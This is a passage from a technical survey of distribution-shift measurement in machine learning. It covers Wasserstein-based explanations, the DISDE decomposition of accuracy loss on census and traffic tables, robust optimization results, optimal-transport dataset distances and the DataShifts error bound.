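A stronger reply is that networks trained on very broad data, such as CLIP, leave out much less. CMMD's agreement with human raters and the improvement from V-JEPA both support this. Such a network might well record both the marker and the lungs in the X-ray example. But a network that records more of what matters probably also records more irrelevant detail, and the distance adds together differences in both.

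Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, offer a way to take the total apart. Their method, WaX, first finds the cheapest transport plan $\gamma^\star$ and then divides the distance among the coordinates according to how far the plan moves the data along each. For $W_2$ with Euclidean distance, the share of coordinate $i$ is

$$R_i=\frac{1}{W_2}\sum_{k,l}\gamma^\star_{kl}\,(x_{ki}-y_{li})^2,$$

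where $x_k$ and $y_l$ are the source and target points. The shares add up to $W_2$. If the plan moves every point by 3 along one coordinate and 4 along another, for example, $W_2$ is 5 and the shares are 1.8 and 3.2.

One test of WaX used pairs of microscope images of the same tissue with two different stains, embedded by three networks trained on pathology images. WaX was given the two sets of embeddings without the pairings. The shares it computed almost perfectly matched the true changes in each coordinate, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 is a perfect match). Because the tissue was the same in both sets, the difference between these broad embeddings reflected a change in rendering.

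A second experiment tested whether removing such coordinates helps. Naumann and colleagues used photographs of the same ten kinds of object from four sources, including Amazon's website and a webcam, and computed embeddings with six pretrained networks. They removed the coordinates that contributed most to the distance between two sources, relative to each coordinate's overall variation, then gave each image from one source the label of the nearest image from the other. Accuracy rose with all six networks. Much of the distance had therefore come from coordinates that hindered recognition of the objects.

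WaX can also use words to describe a shift. Naumann and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to compare 10,000 faces from CelebA with 10,000 from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They looked for the single direction that accounted for the largest share of the distance, which was about 26%. The pairs of images that differed most along this direction suggested that Labeled Faces in the Wild contains fewer young women. Because CLIP puts words and images in the same space, they could also look for the words that best matched the direction. They found the names of female celebrities and words connected with politics, such as "congressman". Using 100 directions accounted for 84% of the distance, and some of these had a clear meaning, such as glasses, tennis equipment or a second person in the picture.

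A person can use such a list, but not the distance alone, to judge which parts of a shift matter for a particular task. A developer of a face recognition system might worry about the second person and ignore the tennis rackets. The developer has to make this judgement because WaX divides up the distance without any information about what the system is for.

WaX helps much less with what an embedding leaves out. Naumann and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations reflect any limitations of the Wasserstein distance they explain. Since the shares add up to the distance and none is negative, they are all zero when the distance is zero. In the X-ray example, WaX applied to the pneumonia network's embedding would assign zero to every coordinate, although the network was wrong about every patient. If an embedding recorded both the marker and the lungs, the distance would be positive, because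 the two occur in different combinations at the two hospitals. But the separate distributions of markers and of healthy and diseased lungs could be the same at both hospitals, so a score that compares one coordinate at a time, such as representation shift, could still be zero.

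## Natural shifts in tabular data, where the labels' relation to the inputs changes

In the X-ray example, the right answer for a given embedding changed because the embedding recorded the hospital's marker and left out the lungs. Tables leave out relevant facts before any embedding is computed. A census record may list someone's age, education and occupation but not how well they speak the local language, so two people with identical records can have very different incomes. If a model is used in a place where the unrecorded facts differ, the right answer for the same record may change, which is a concept shift. If the recorded features keep the same distribution, every distance between the input distributions is zero despite this shift.

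In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the performance loss under real shifts comes from concept shift and how much from covariate shift. Their benchmark is called WhyShift.

### Five datasets and 22 methods

Three of the datasets come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Their tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a young adult lives at the same address as a year ago, and whether a low-income person has public health insurance. The other two datasets concern traffic, and their tasks are to predict whether a road accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained models on data from one state or city and tested them on data from another. For health insurance, they also tested models on later years.

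Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including logistic regression, small neural networks, five kinds of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), and methods for rebalancing the data or making predictions fairer. The 22 also include tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which combine many decision trees and are usually among the most accurate methods on tabular data. They trained more than 86,000 models, and their main analysis covers 169 source-target pairs.

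Earlier tabular benchmarks mostly compared demographic groups, such as by training on white men and testing on non-white women. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the first group usually did nearly as well on the second as the best model trained on the second, so these benchmarks contain little concept shift. The gap between the two models was much larger on most of the new pairs.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy in two

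To separate the two kinds of shift, Liu and colleagues used DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) designed it around the problem that Chen and Xia raise for definitions of concept shift: an input's label can differ between the source and target only if both contain such inputs.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. DISDE compares the two on a *shared distribution* $S$ with density

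$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is high only where both $p$ and $q$ are high. Let $R_P(x)$ be a fixed model's average loss on source examples with input $x$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on target examples with the same input. The rise in loss then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{covariate shift}}.$$

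The middle term keeps the inputs fixed and changes only how the labels relate to them. The first and last terms keep that relation fixed and change the inputs. The first is large if the target has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly, and the last is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Nobody has samples from $S$, so DISDE reweights the samples that exist:

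1. Train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
2. Weight each source example by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source. (If the samples differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
3. Average the model's losses with these weights, which gives $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$.
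4. Combine these with the ordinary average losses on the source and the target.

The weights are right because $s/p$ is proportional to $q/(p+q)$, the probability that an input came from the target when $p$ and $q$ are equally likely beforehand.

Suppose the source is 80% students and 20% older workers, and the target is the reverse. A model gets 10% of students and 20% of older workers wrong in the source, but 20% and 30% wrong in the target. Its overall error rises from 12% to 28%. Weighting source students by 0.2 and source older workers by 0.8 gives a shared distribution that is half students and half older workers. On it, the error is 15% with the source's labels and 25% with the target's. Concept shift therefore accounts for 10 points of the 16-point rise, and each of the two covariate terms accounts for 3.

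Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose causes they knew. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as an input, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to concept shift. When they added education as an input and again trained only on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland reached 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and DISDE correctly attributed the loss to covariate shift. Reweighting the same data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

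Unlike a Wasserstein distance, DISDE measures the drop in one particular model's performance, so a large shift that does not hurt the model adds nothing to the total. It needs labelled examples from the target. It can also understate concept shift when the labels change mainly for inputs that are rare in the source, because the shared distribution gives those inputs little weight. DISDE then attributes most of the drop to the last covariate term.

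### Where the accuracy went

Liu and colleagues picked seven pairs for closer study. They made the last one artificially by oversampling younger Californians in the source and older ones in the target to create a covariate shift. The final column gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in models' target accuracy that a straight-line fit on their source accuracy explains, across all the methods and configurations.

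| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Same address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
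| Income, younger to older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Among all the pairs that lost more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% and for over 60% of it in 70.2%. In the paper's introduction, the figure for pairs that suffer primarily from concept shift is 80%, and the difference isn't explained. The introduction also gives the number of pairs that lost more than 8 points as 169, but according to the appendix that is the number of all pairs, including those that lost little accuracy. The two percentages fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47, so the finding is probably based on far fewer than 169 pairs.

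A much larger follow-up, *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), applied DISDE to 7,650 shifts between states in the three census tasks and again found mostly concept shift. But covariate shift was the larger part of most drops above 5 points for accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota, and for the shifts between years.

### Accuracy on the line

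Earlier research, mostly on images, had found that when models' accuracy on the target is plotted against their accuracy on the source, the points lie close to a straight line. When this relation, known as *accuracy on the line*, holds, a developer can choose the model that does best on the source and expect it to do best on the target too.

The relation was weak in the five pairs where concept shift dominated, with $R^2$ between 0.04 and 0.51, and the ranking of the methods changed from pair to pair. A larger share of concept shift doesn't always mean a worse fit, since the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit of the five. The comparison is between these five pairs and the other two, one of which is artificial.

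*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a clearer trend. Over 15 tasks and 19 types of model, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, and accounting for the change in label proportions raised $R^2$ to 0.993. This conflicts less with Liu and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they compared models on one shift at a time, whereas a correlation over many tasks is high if some tasks are harder than others in both the source and the target. Knowing that income is easier to predict than something else doesn't help someone choose the best model for Puerto Rico.

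### A missing column in Puerto Rico

To find out why the income model failed in Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues trained one model on California and one on Puerto Rico, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to find where their predictions differed most. The difference was large for college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore added a column from the census survey for how well each person speaks English. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the accuracy gap with California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

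A missing column causes a concept shift through an average. If $U$ is the unrecorded variable,

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P(u\mid X),$$

so $P(Y\mid X)$ changes when $P(u\mid X)$ does, even if $P(Y\mid X,u)$ stays the same. Suppose that 60% of graduates who speak English well earn over $50,000, and 20% of other graduates do. Where 90% of graduates speak it well, 56% of all graduates earn that much, and the best guess for a graduate is "yes". Where only 20% do, the figure is 28%, and the best guess is "no".

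English explained only part of the shift. In the income data, 41% of Californians but only 11% of Puerto Ricans earned over $50,000. Predicting "no" for everyone in Puerto Rico would have been right 89% of the time, more often than XGBoost was even with the new column. This difference in income rates looks like label shift, but DISDE counts its effect on $P(Y\mid X)$ as concept shift. The new column also brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so the right column to add depends on the target.

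The loss of accuracy in Puerto Rico would have been hard to predict from the inputs alone. If we divide the people in the income data into four groups, by sex and by whether they are white, we have to move 4.7% of people to another group to turn California's mix into Puerto Rico's, and 28% to turn it into South Dakota's (these are total variation distances). Yet XGBoost lost about as much accuracy in Puerto Rico (10.3 points) as in South Dakota (9.9 points). A distance on all nine features, rather than just sex and race, could rank the two places differently, but it still couldn't account for people's English, which the table didn't include.

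Another remedy, besides adding columns, is to add labelled data. Liu and colleagues added labelled records for 250 Puerto Ricans to the training data, and this helped more when they chose people from the group where the two models disagreed than when they chose at random.

### Does this apply to images and text?

Liu and colleagues think that strong concept shift is less likely in vision and language, unless the labels are very noisy. People usually label a photograph by looking at it, so the pixels contain most of what determines the label. This is plausible, but it applies to the whole image, not to the information a network retains from it.

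Cai and colleagues studied networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. One network had ordinary training, and the other had domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards embeddings that a classifier cannot sort into source and target. Cai and colleagues ran DISDE on the embeddings instead of the images. The adversarial network lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of embeddings, but much more to changes in the labels that went with a given embedding. Overall, it did no better on the new images than the ordinary network. Bringing the two distributions of embeddings closer together had shifted the loss towards changes in the labels, which a distance between embeddings cannot detect.

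### The record of distributionally robust optimization

In the 2023 benchmark, DRO methods were competitive on three of the seven pairs and did worse on the others, even though DRO seems made for developers who don't know where a model will be used. Their accuracy also depended heavily on their settings. Liu and colleagues later expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (last revised in August 2025). They found that the robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

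None of the five DRO methods in the 2023 benchmark used a Wasserstein ball. Zeng and colleagues included Wasserstein DRO in their comparison, but their main results use a different method to represent DRO, so those results provide little evidence about whether Wasserstein DRO beats ordinary training.

The ball of Sinha and colleagues would probably not help in Puerto Rico, because every distribution in it keeps the training data's proportions of labels. A ball around California contains only populations in which 41% of people earn over $50,000, so Puerto Rico, where only 11% do, lies outside it at any radius.

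Many other DRO methods reweight the training examples and so can change the proportions of the labels. But they optimize for the reweighting that hurts the model most, which may not resemble data from any real place. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a 2024 talk on the same project, Namkoong describes a direct test in which the researchers trained tree ensembles on the worst-case distribution from a Kullback-Leibler ball. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the states fell a lot.

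These tests arguably take DRO outside its assumptions, because its guarantee covers only target distributions inside the ambiguity set. The 2023 comparison also put DRO at a disadvantage by using neural networks for DRO, while many of the competing methods used tree ensembles, which are hard to combine with DRO. The DRO methods improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose the settings using labelled data from Puerto Rico.

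These points explain some of the poor results, but not all. DRO is designed for the worst case, so the fairest test is the state where a model does worst, and Namkoong reports that DRO was unreliable there too. Without data from the target, a developer also cannot check whether the target lies in the ambiguity set. Namkoong concludes that researchers should build these sets from evidence about real shifts instead of choosing them for mathematical convenience. One way is to let only certain features vary, but in tests of a DRO method that did this, performance depended heavily on which features were chosen.

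### Hidden confounders

If missing variables are the main problem, other approaches to robustness should also perform poorly. One approach uses only the features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causal relationships stay the same across domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular tasks. Models that used every available feature outperformed models restricted to causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. Nastl and Hardt say that this doesn't contradict the theory, but that real tables are unlikely to meet its assumptions.

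*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a hidden *confounder* as an explanation for such shifts. This is an unrecorded variable $U$ that affects both the features and the outcome. When the distribution of $U$ changes, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ can all change at once, but most robust methods assume that at least one of the last two stays fixed. $P(X,Y\mid U)$ does stay fixed, but the data do not include $U$.

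In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues built several environments in which $Y$ rises with $X$ within each, but set the hidden variable $U$ so that environments with higher $X$ have lower $Y$. A regression on the pooled data showed $Y$ falling as $X$ rises. Methods designed for new environments, including a form of DRO that minimizes the loss of the worst group, gave much the same wrong result. Adding the average and spread of $X$ in each environment to the regression corrected the direction, and adding a feature related to $U$ improved its predictions further. This would explain why features that don't cause the outcome can still help, since they carry information about the missing variable. The English column in Puerto Rico may have helped in a similar way.

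### Tabular foundation models and a few labels from the target

Since these benchmarks began, tree ensembles have gained strong competitors in *tabular foundation models*, which are networks trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, these models use its labelled rows as context and predict the missing labels without further training.

Tabular foundation models are still vulnerable when the mix of people changes. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data. On test data with equal numbers from each group, TabPFN-3, a leading such model, had an average accuracy of about 66% but only about 31% on its worst group. When it classified someone from a small group, it typically gave only 23% of its attention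 to training examples from that group.

Kim and colleagues repaired this with DRO. They grouped the training examples by clustering their embeddings within each class, then trained the model for the worst mixture of those groups. They adjusted only 8,320 parameters, about 0.016% of the model. The typical share of attention going to a small group's own examples rose to 56%. Worst-group accuracy improved on average across five real benchmarks and the census income data, while average accuracy on the benchmarks stayed competitive.

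A second version of their method uses a Wasserstein ball only for the inputs, letting each one move a limited distance. It handles changes in the labels separately, by mixing the model's predictions from different parts of the training data. Both versions suit the problem because Kim and colleagues assume that the target contains the same groups as the source in different proportions. If the groups differ in an unrecorded variable, a change in their proportions is a concept shift. The ambiguity set can cover this kind of shift, but not a relationship that appears nowhere in the training data.

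To learn the new relation between inputs and labels, a developer needs labels from the target, though possibly not many. Zeng and colleagues turned each row of a table into sentences of the form "The [feature] is [value]", used a language model to convert them into an embedding, and trained a small network on the embeddings. They first compared this approach with methods that used the raw table, including Wasserstein DRO. Among the pairs of source and target states where one approach was clearly better, the embeddings did better in 85% for income, 78% for changes of address and only 45% for health insurance. Retraining the small network on 32 labelled people from the target state raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%.

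The labels helped most where concept shift was strongest. For health insurance, they raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, by 1.2 points on average over all pairs and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the most concept shift. The method needed 64 labels in total, because Zeng and colleagues used another 32 to choose each model's settings. When they used all 64 to choose settings, the results were clearly worse on two of the three tasks. Background information helped less consistently. Adding an embedding of Wikipedia's account of each state's economy improved the retrained network on health insurance but made it worse at predicting changes of address.

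## Adding labels to the transport problem

A distance between inputs cannot detect a concept shift like the one in Puerto Rico, because it doesn't use labels. One remedy is to transport labelled examples instead, which requires a cost for changing a label. Sinha et al. and Kumar et al. make that cost infinite, so two datasets are infinitely far apart if their label proportions differ even slightly. Two later methods use a finite cost. The Optimal Transport Dataset Distance (OTDD) compares two labels by comparing the examples that have them, while DataShifts directly compares the labels of matched examples. Both need labelled examples from the target.

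### Labels as clouds of examples

Labels that are numbers, such as temperatures, come with a distance. "Car" and "dog" do not, and two datasets may have no classes in common. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, therefore represent each label $y$ by the distribution of the inputs that carry it, $\alpha_y=P(X\mid Y=y)$. The label "dog" becomes a cloud of dog pictures, and the distance between two labels is the Wasserstein distance between their clouds. The cost of moving one labelled example to another combines this with the distance between the inputs:

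$$d_Z\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)=\bigl(d_X(x,x')^p+W_p^p(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\bigr)^{1/p}.$$

The OTDD is the average of $d_Z^p$ under the cheapest plan, so one transport problem sits inside another.

Suppose two datasets contain the same four images, at the corners of a unit square. The first dataset groups them into left and right classes, the second into top and bottom. Any distance between the inputs alone is zero. With $p=1$, turning either class of the first dataset into either class of the second means leaving one image in place and moving the other across the diagonal, an average distance of $\sqrt2/2$. The OTDD is therefore about 0.71, which reflects the change in grouping.

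The OTDD does not change when the classes are renamed. Let the source points be 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1, and let the target points be 0.1 and 1.1. If the target labels are also 0 and 1, each point moves by 0.1 and its class moves by 0.1, which gives an OTDD of 0.2. If the target labels are 1 and 0, the OTDD is still 0.2, though a classifier that was always right on the source is now always wrong. This is harmless in transfer learning, the use Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had in mind, because developers retrain the model on the target and it learns the new names. It matters when nobody retrains the model, because no concept shift could cause more errors than swapping the labels.

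### Does the distance predict successful transfer?

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi trained a small network on one dataset, retrained its last layers on another, and measured how much the first round of training reduced the error. They used MNIST, postal digits, handwritten letters, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. In two other experiments, they altered the source images, for example by cropping or rotating them, and checked which changes brought them closer to the target. For text, they measured distances between embeddings from the language model BERT. They trained BERT on one dataset and then on 100 examples per class from another.

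| Experiment | Rank correlation of distance with benefit or accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pairs of character and clothing datasets | −0.59 |
| Altered MNIST digits to postal digits | −0.85 |
| Altered ImageNet photographs to CIFAR-10 | −0.74 |
| Pairs of text datasets | −0.59 |

The correlations are negative because transfer worked better between closer datasets. They are fairly strong, but in the photograph experiment accuracy varied by only about two percentage points, so picking the nearest version would have gained little. MNIST's nearest neighbour was the set of handwritten letters rather than the postal digits, and training on letters first did help most with MNIST. The transport plan between MNIST and the postal digits matched most digits with their counterparts, even though the calculation never used the digits' names.

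The exact OTDD is slow because, in the worst case, the time to compare the labels grows with roughly the fifth power of the number of examples. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi approximate it by fitting a Gaussian to each class and applying the formula behind the Fréchet Inception Distance. The result never exceeds the exact OTDD and was very close to it on MNIST. As with the Fréchet distance, though, the approximation compares classes only by their means and covariances. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi warn that the Gaussian assumption may be unrealistic for some data and recommend trying the distance on identical or nearly identical datasets first.

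### The sliced version

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, avoid the large transport problems by reducing each labelled example to a single number. For ordinary vectors, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random direction $\theta$ and compute the projection $t=\theta^\top x$ of every input.
2. Summarise each class by the averages of $t^\lambda/\lambda!$ over its members, for five randomly chosen powers $\lambda$.
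3. Add each example's own projection to the five averages for its class, using random weights.
4. Sort the resulting numbers in each dataset and match them in order, which solves a one-dimensional transport problem exactly.
5. Repeat with thousands of random choices and average the results.

For instance, if a class has two members with projections 1 and 3, its average is 2 for $\lambda=1$ and 2.5 for $\lambda=2$. Using several powers preserves information about the shape of the class that the mean alone would lose.

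The sliced version's running time is almost proportional to the number of examples and does not depend on the number of classes. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the older dataset distances ran out of memory at around 30,000 examples, while the sliced version handled the full datasets. *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) describes other shortcuts, including one that first assigns coordinates to the labels, but that method still requires solving some of the transport problems.

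The sliced version seems to lose little accuracy. On the text datasets, the sliced and exact versions had the same linear correlation with the results of transfer (0.48), though the exact version had a slightly stronger rank correlation. The sliced version took about a tenth of the time. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with altered photographs, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.74 for the sliced version and −0.70 for the exact one.

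The results on characters and clothing are less encouraging for both versions of the distance. Here Nguyen and colleagues measured how far a transferred network fell short of one trained on the full target dataset. The rank correlation between distance and shortfall was 0.40 for the sliced version and about the same for the exact one, which is a weak basis for choosing a dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, who measured success differently.

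The sliced version also does not use the names of the labels. Detecting swapped labels requires comparing the labels themselves, which means deciding which examples to compare.

### Concept shift without shared inputs

In the example with swapped labels, the only source inputs are 0 and 1, and the only target inputs are 0.1 and 1.1. No input has a label in both distributions, so the usual definition of concept shift cannot be applied.

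Chen and Xia show how this undermines a 2019 error bound by Zhao and colleagues. The bound includes the average difference between the source's labelling rule $f_S$ and the target's rule $f_T$, taken over either the source inputs or the target inputs. Over the target inputs, the average depends on $f_S(0.1)$ and $f_S(1.1)$. The concept shift is 0 if these values are 1 and 0 respectively, and 1 if they are 0 and 1. Both choices fit the source perfectly. More source data wouldn't help, because a conditional probability is defined through its averages over regions, and changing it where the source has no probability doesn't change those averages. The average over source inputs has the same problem with $f_T$.

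Chen and Xia solve this by comparing labels at two different inputs. An earlier version of their paper, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025), distinguishes a *point* shift, measured at one input, from a *pair* shift, measured between a source input and a target input. A pair shift is defined even when the source and target inputs don't overlap, because each label comes from a dataset that contains its input. A transport plan determines which inputs to pair.

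An ordinary Wasserstein plan isn't quite enough to define concept shift, because there may be several optimal plans. Suppose the source points 0 and 1 have labels 0 and 1, and the target points 1 and 2 have labels 1 and 0. Under $W_1$, moving both source points by 1 is optimal, and so is moving 0 to 2 and leaving 1 in place. The concept shift would be 1 under the first plan and 0 under the second.

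*Entropic transport* removes the ambiguity by adding a penalty:

$$W_\beta(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d_X]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\bigr\}.$$

Here $P\otimes Q$ pairs source and target points at random, so the penalty grows as the plan departs from random pairing. For any $\beta>0$ there is exactly one best plan. It spreads each point's probability over several partners, most of them nearby if $\beta$ is small. In the example, all plans have the same average cost, so the best plan is random pairing. Half of its pairs have different labels, so the concept shift is 0.5. The penalty also makes the plan faster to compute, using the Sinkhorn algorithm.

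### The DataShifts bound

DataShifts, which Chen and Xia presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports two numbers. The X shift $S_X$ is the entropic distance $W_\beta$ between the inputs. The Y|X shift is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs, under the best plan $\gamma^*$:

$$S_{Y\mid X}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma^*}\bigl[W_1\bigl(P_S(Y\mid x),\,P_T(Y\mid x')\bigr)\bigr].$$

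If every input has one definite label, this is just the average distance between the two labels in a pair. The errors of a model $h$ on the source and the target then satisfy

$$\epsilon_T(h)\le\epsilon_S(h)+L_hL'_\ell\,S_X+L_\ell\,S_{Y\mid X}.$$

$L_h$ limits how fast the model's prediction changes with the input, $L'_\ell$ how fast the loss changes with the prediction, and $L_\ell$ how fast the loss changes with the true label.

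The proof builds a coupling of the labelled datasets by first pairing the inputs according to $\gamma^*$, then pairing the labels within each pair of inputs so that the expected distance between labels is as small as possible. Chen and Xia's inequality for couplings of labelled examples then gives the bound. The entropy penalty is never negative, so including it in $S_X$ can only make the bound looser.

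In the example with swapped labels, the best plan pairs 0 with 0.1 and 1 with 1.1. If we ignore the entropy term, the X shift is 0.1 and the Y|X shift is 1. Suppose the model predicts $h(x)=x$ and the loss is the absolute error, so all three constants are 1. The model makes no error on the source. On the target, its errors are 0.9 and 1.1, an average of 1, and the bound is $0+0.1+1=1.1$. If the target labels were not swapped, the average error and the bound would both be 0.1. DataShifts thus distinguishes two cases that have the same OTDD.

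Computing the bound requires target labels, and anyone who has those can measure the target error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a rise in error than for predicting one. DISDE also explains such rises, but it compares labels at the same inputs and needs the source and target to overlap.

The concept shift that DataShifts reports can include the effect of a change in the mix of inputs, because it compares the labels of different inputs. Suppose the source is half cats and half dogs and the target is 90% dogs, and neither label has changed its meaning. Any transport plan has to pair at least 40% of the probability across the two classes, so the Y|X shift is at least 0.4 if the labels are 1 apart.

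### Sampling error in many dimensions

Both shifts have to be estimated from samples, and in many dimensions samples from the same distribution look far apart. When $\beta$ is small, the error from estimating $W_\beta$ with $N$ points in $d$ dimensions shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$. Halving the error takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and $10^{21}$ in 70. Chen and Xia drew two samples from one normal distribution, so the true distance was zero. The estimated distance rose steeply with the number of dimensions, and much larger samples barely lowered it.

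Their correction splits the source sample into halves $S_1$ and $S_2$ and the target sample into halves $T_1$ and $T_2$. Distances between halves of the same sample contain only sampling error, so they subtract these from the distances between source and target:

$$\hat S_X=\Bigl|\tfrac12W_\beta(S_1,T_1)^2+\tfrac12W_\beta(S_2,T_2)^2-\tfrac12W_\beta(S_1,S_2)^2-\tfrac12W_\beta(T_1,T_2)^2\Bigr|^{1/2}.$$

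If half of the source sample is 5 away from half of the target sample, and two halves of the same sample are 4 apart, the corrected distance is $\sqrt{25-16}=3$. In Chen and Xia's 70-dimensional test, the corrected estimate stayed accurate as they moved one normal distribution away from another.

That test may make the method look more accurate than it is. Papp and Sherlock (2022), in *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples*, study a similar correction for the squared $W_2$ distance. They prove that it is exact on average when two distributions differ only in their means, which is the only kind of difference in Chen and Xia's test. It can be wrong in other cases. In one of their examples, two normal distributions in the plane have the same mean, but the first has a variance of 1 in both directions and the second has variances of 2 and 1/4.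 The true squared distance is 0.42. With one point in each sample, subtracting half of each self-distance, as DataShifts does, gives an average of exactly zero.

Larger samples solve this problem in two dimensions, but in high dimensions even matched points remain far apart, so the correction may still cancel much of a real change in spread.

Chen and Xia prove that, for $\beta=0$, the corrected estimate approaches the true distance once the samples are large enough, but the required sample size grows exponentially with the dimension. For an error of 0.1 in 70 dimensions, the proof requires more than $10^{72}$ points times a constant that depends on the distribution. The correction may work well with far fewer points, but this guarantee doesn't explain why.

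Chen and Xia do not correct the plan they use for the Y|X shift. They argue that high dimension distorts the distances between points more than it distorts the pairing. This is plausible, but their theorem on the plan's stability doesn't establish it. The theorem's error bound depends on the distance between each sample and its true distribution, which also shrinks very slowly as the sample grows.

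Separately, noisy labels inflate the estimate because it compares individual labels, while the definition compares distributions of labels. Suppose that 30% of people with any given record have a high income, in both the source and the target. The true Y|X shift is zero, but the labels of a random person from the source and a random person from the target will differ 42% of the time, so DataShifts reports 0.42. In Chen and Xia's simulation, where the true shift was 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the labels' standard deviation was 0.5, and by 1.45 when it was 2. This error matters a great deal for tables like the census data. Running DataShifts on two halves of the source would show how much of the reported shift is noise.

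### Enzymes, coloured digits and drawings

Chen and Xia first tested the bound on data from a public competition to predict how well enzymes withstand heat. The data cover 180 families of enzymes and about 9,000 mutations, and thousands of entrants had struggled to predict results for new families. Chen and Xia trained a small network with 20 input features on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. The bound was mostly a little above the actual error and rose with it. They attribute the competition's difficulty to the large Y|X shift between families. Part of that shift may come from their choice of training families, which were the 60 with the smallest errors in a preliminary run.

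The close match is not very surprising. The estimated Y|X shift is the average difference between each target label and the labels of the source examples paired with it, which is also the error of a very simple predictor that copies its answer from a matched source example. If copying works badly on a family, a trained network will probably do badly on it too.

The second test used ColoredMNIST, in which a digit's colour is linked to its label during training and the link reverses in one of the test domains. Chen and Xia measured distances between the network's 128-dimensional embeddings. With the reversed domain as the target, the X shift was about 0.51 and the Y|X shift about 1.45, though the two aren't directly comparable because they are in different units. The Y|X shift rose only to 1.49 as $\beta$ increased from 0.001 to 0.2. During training, the bound followed the test error well.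 Two training methods that reduce the distance between domains had lower bounds and lower errors than ordinary training.

The last test used PACS, a set of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The network, whose embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. The bound was much looser here, though it still rose and fell with the error within each training run. It could help a developer see whether a network is getting better or worse, but it gives little idea of how large the error is.

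### When the plan pairs the wrong examples

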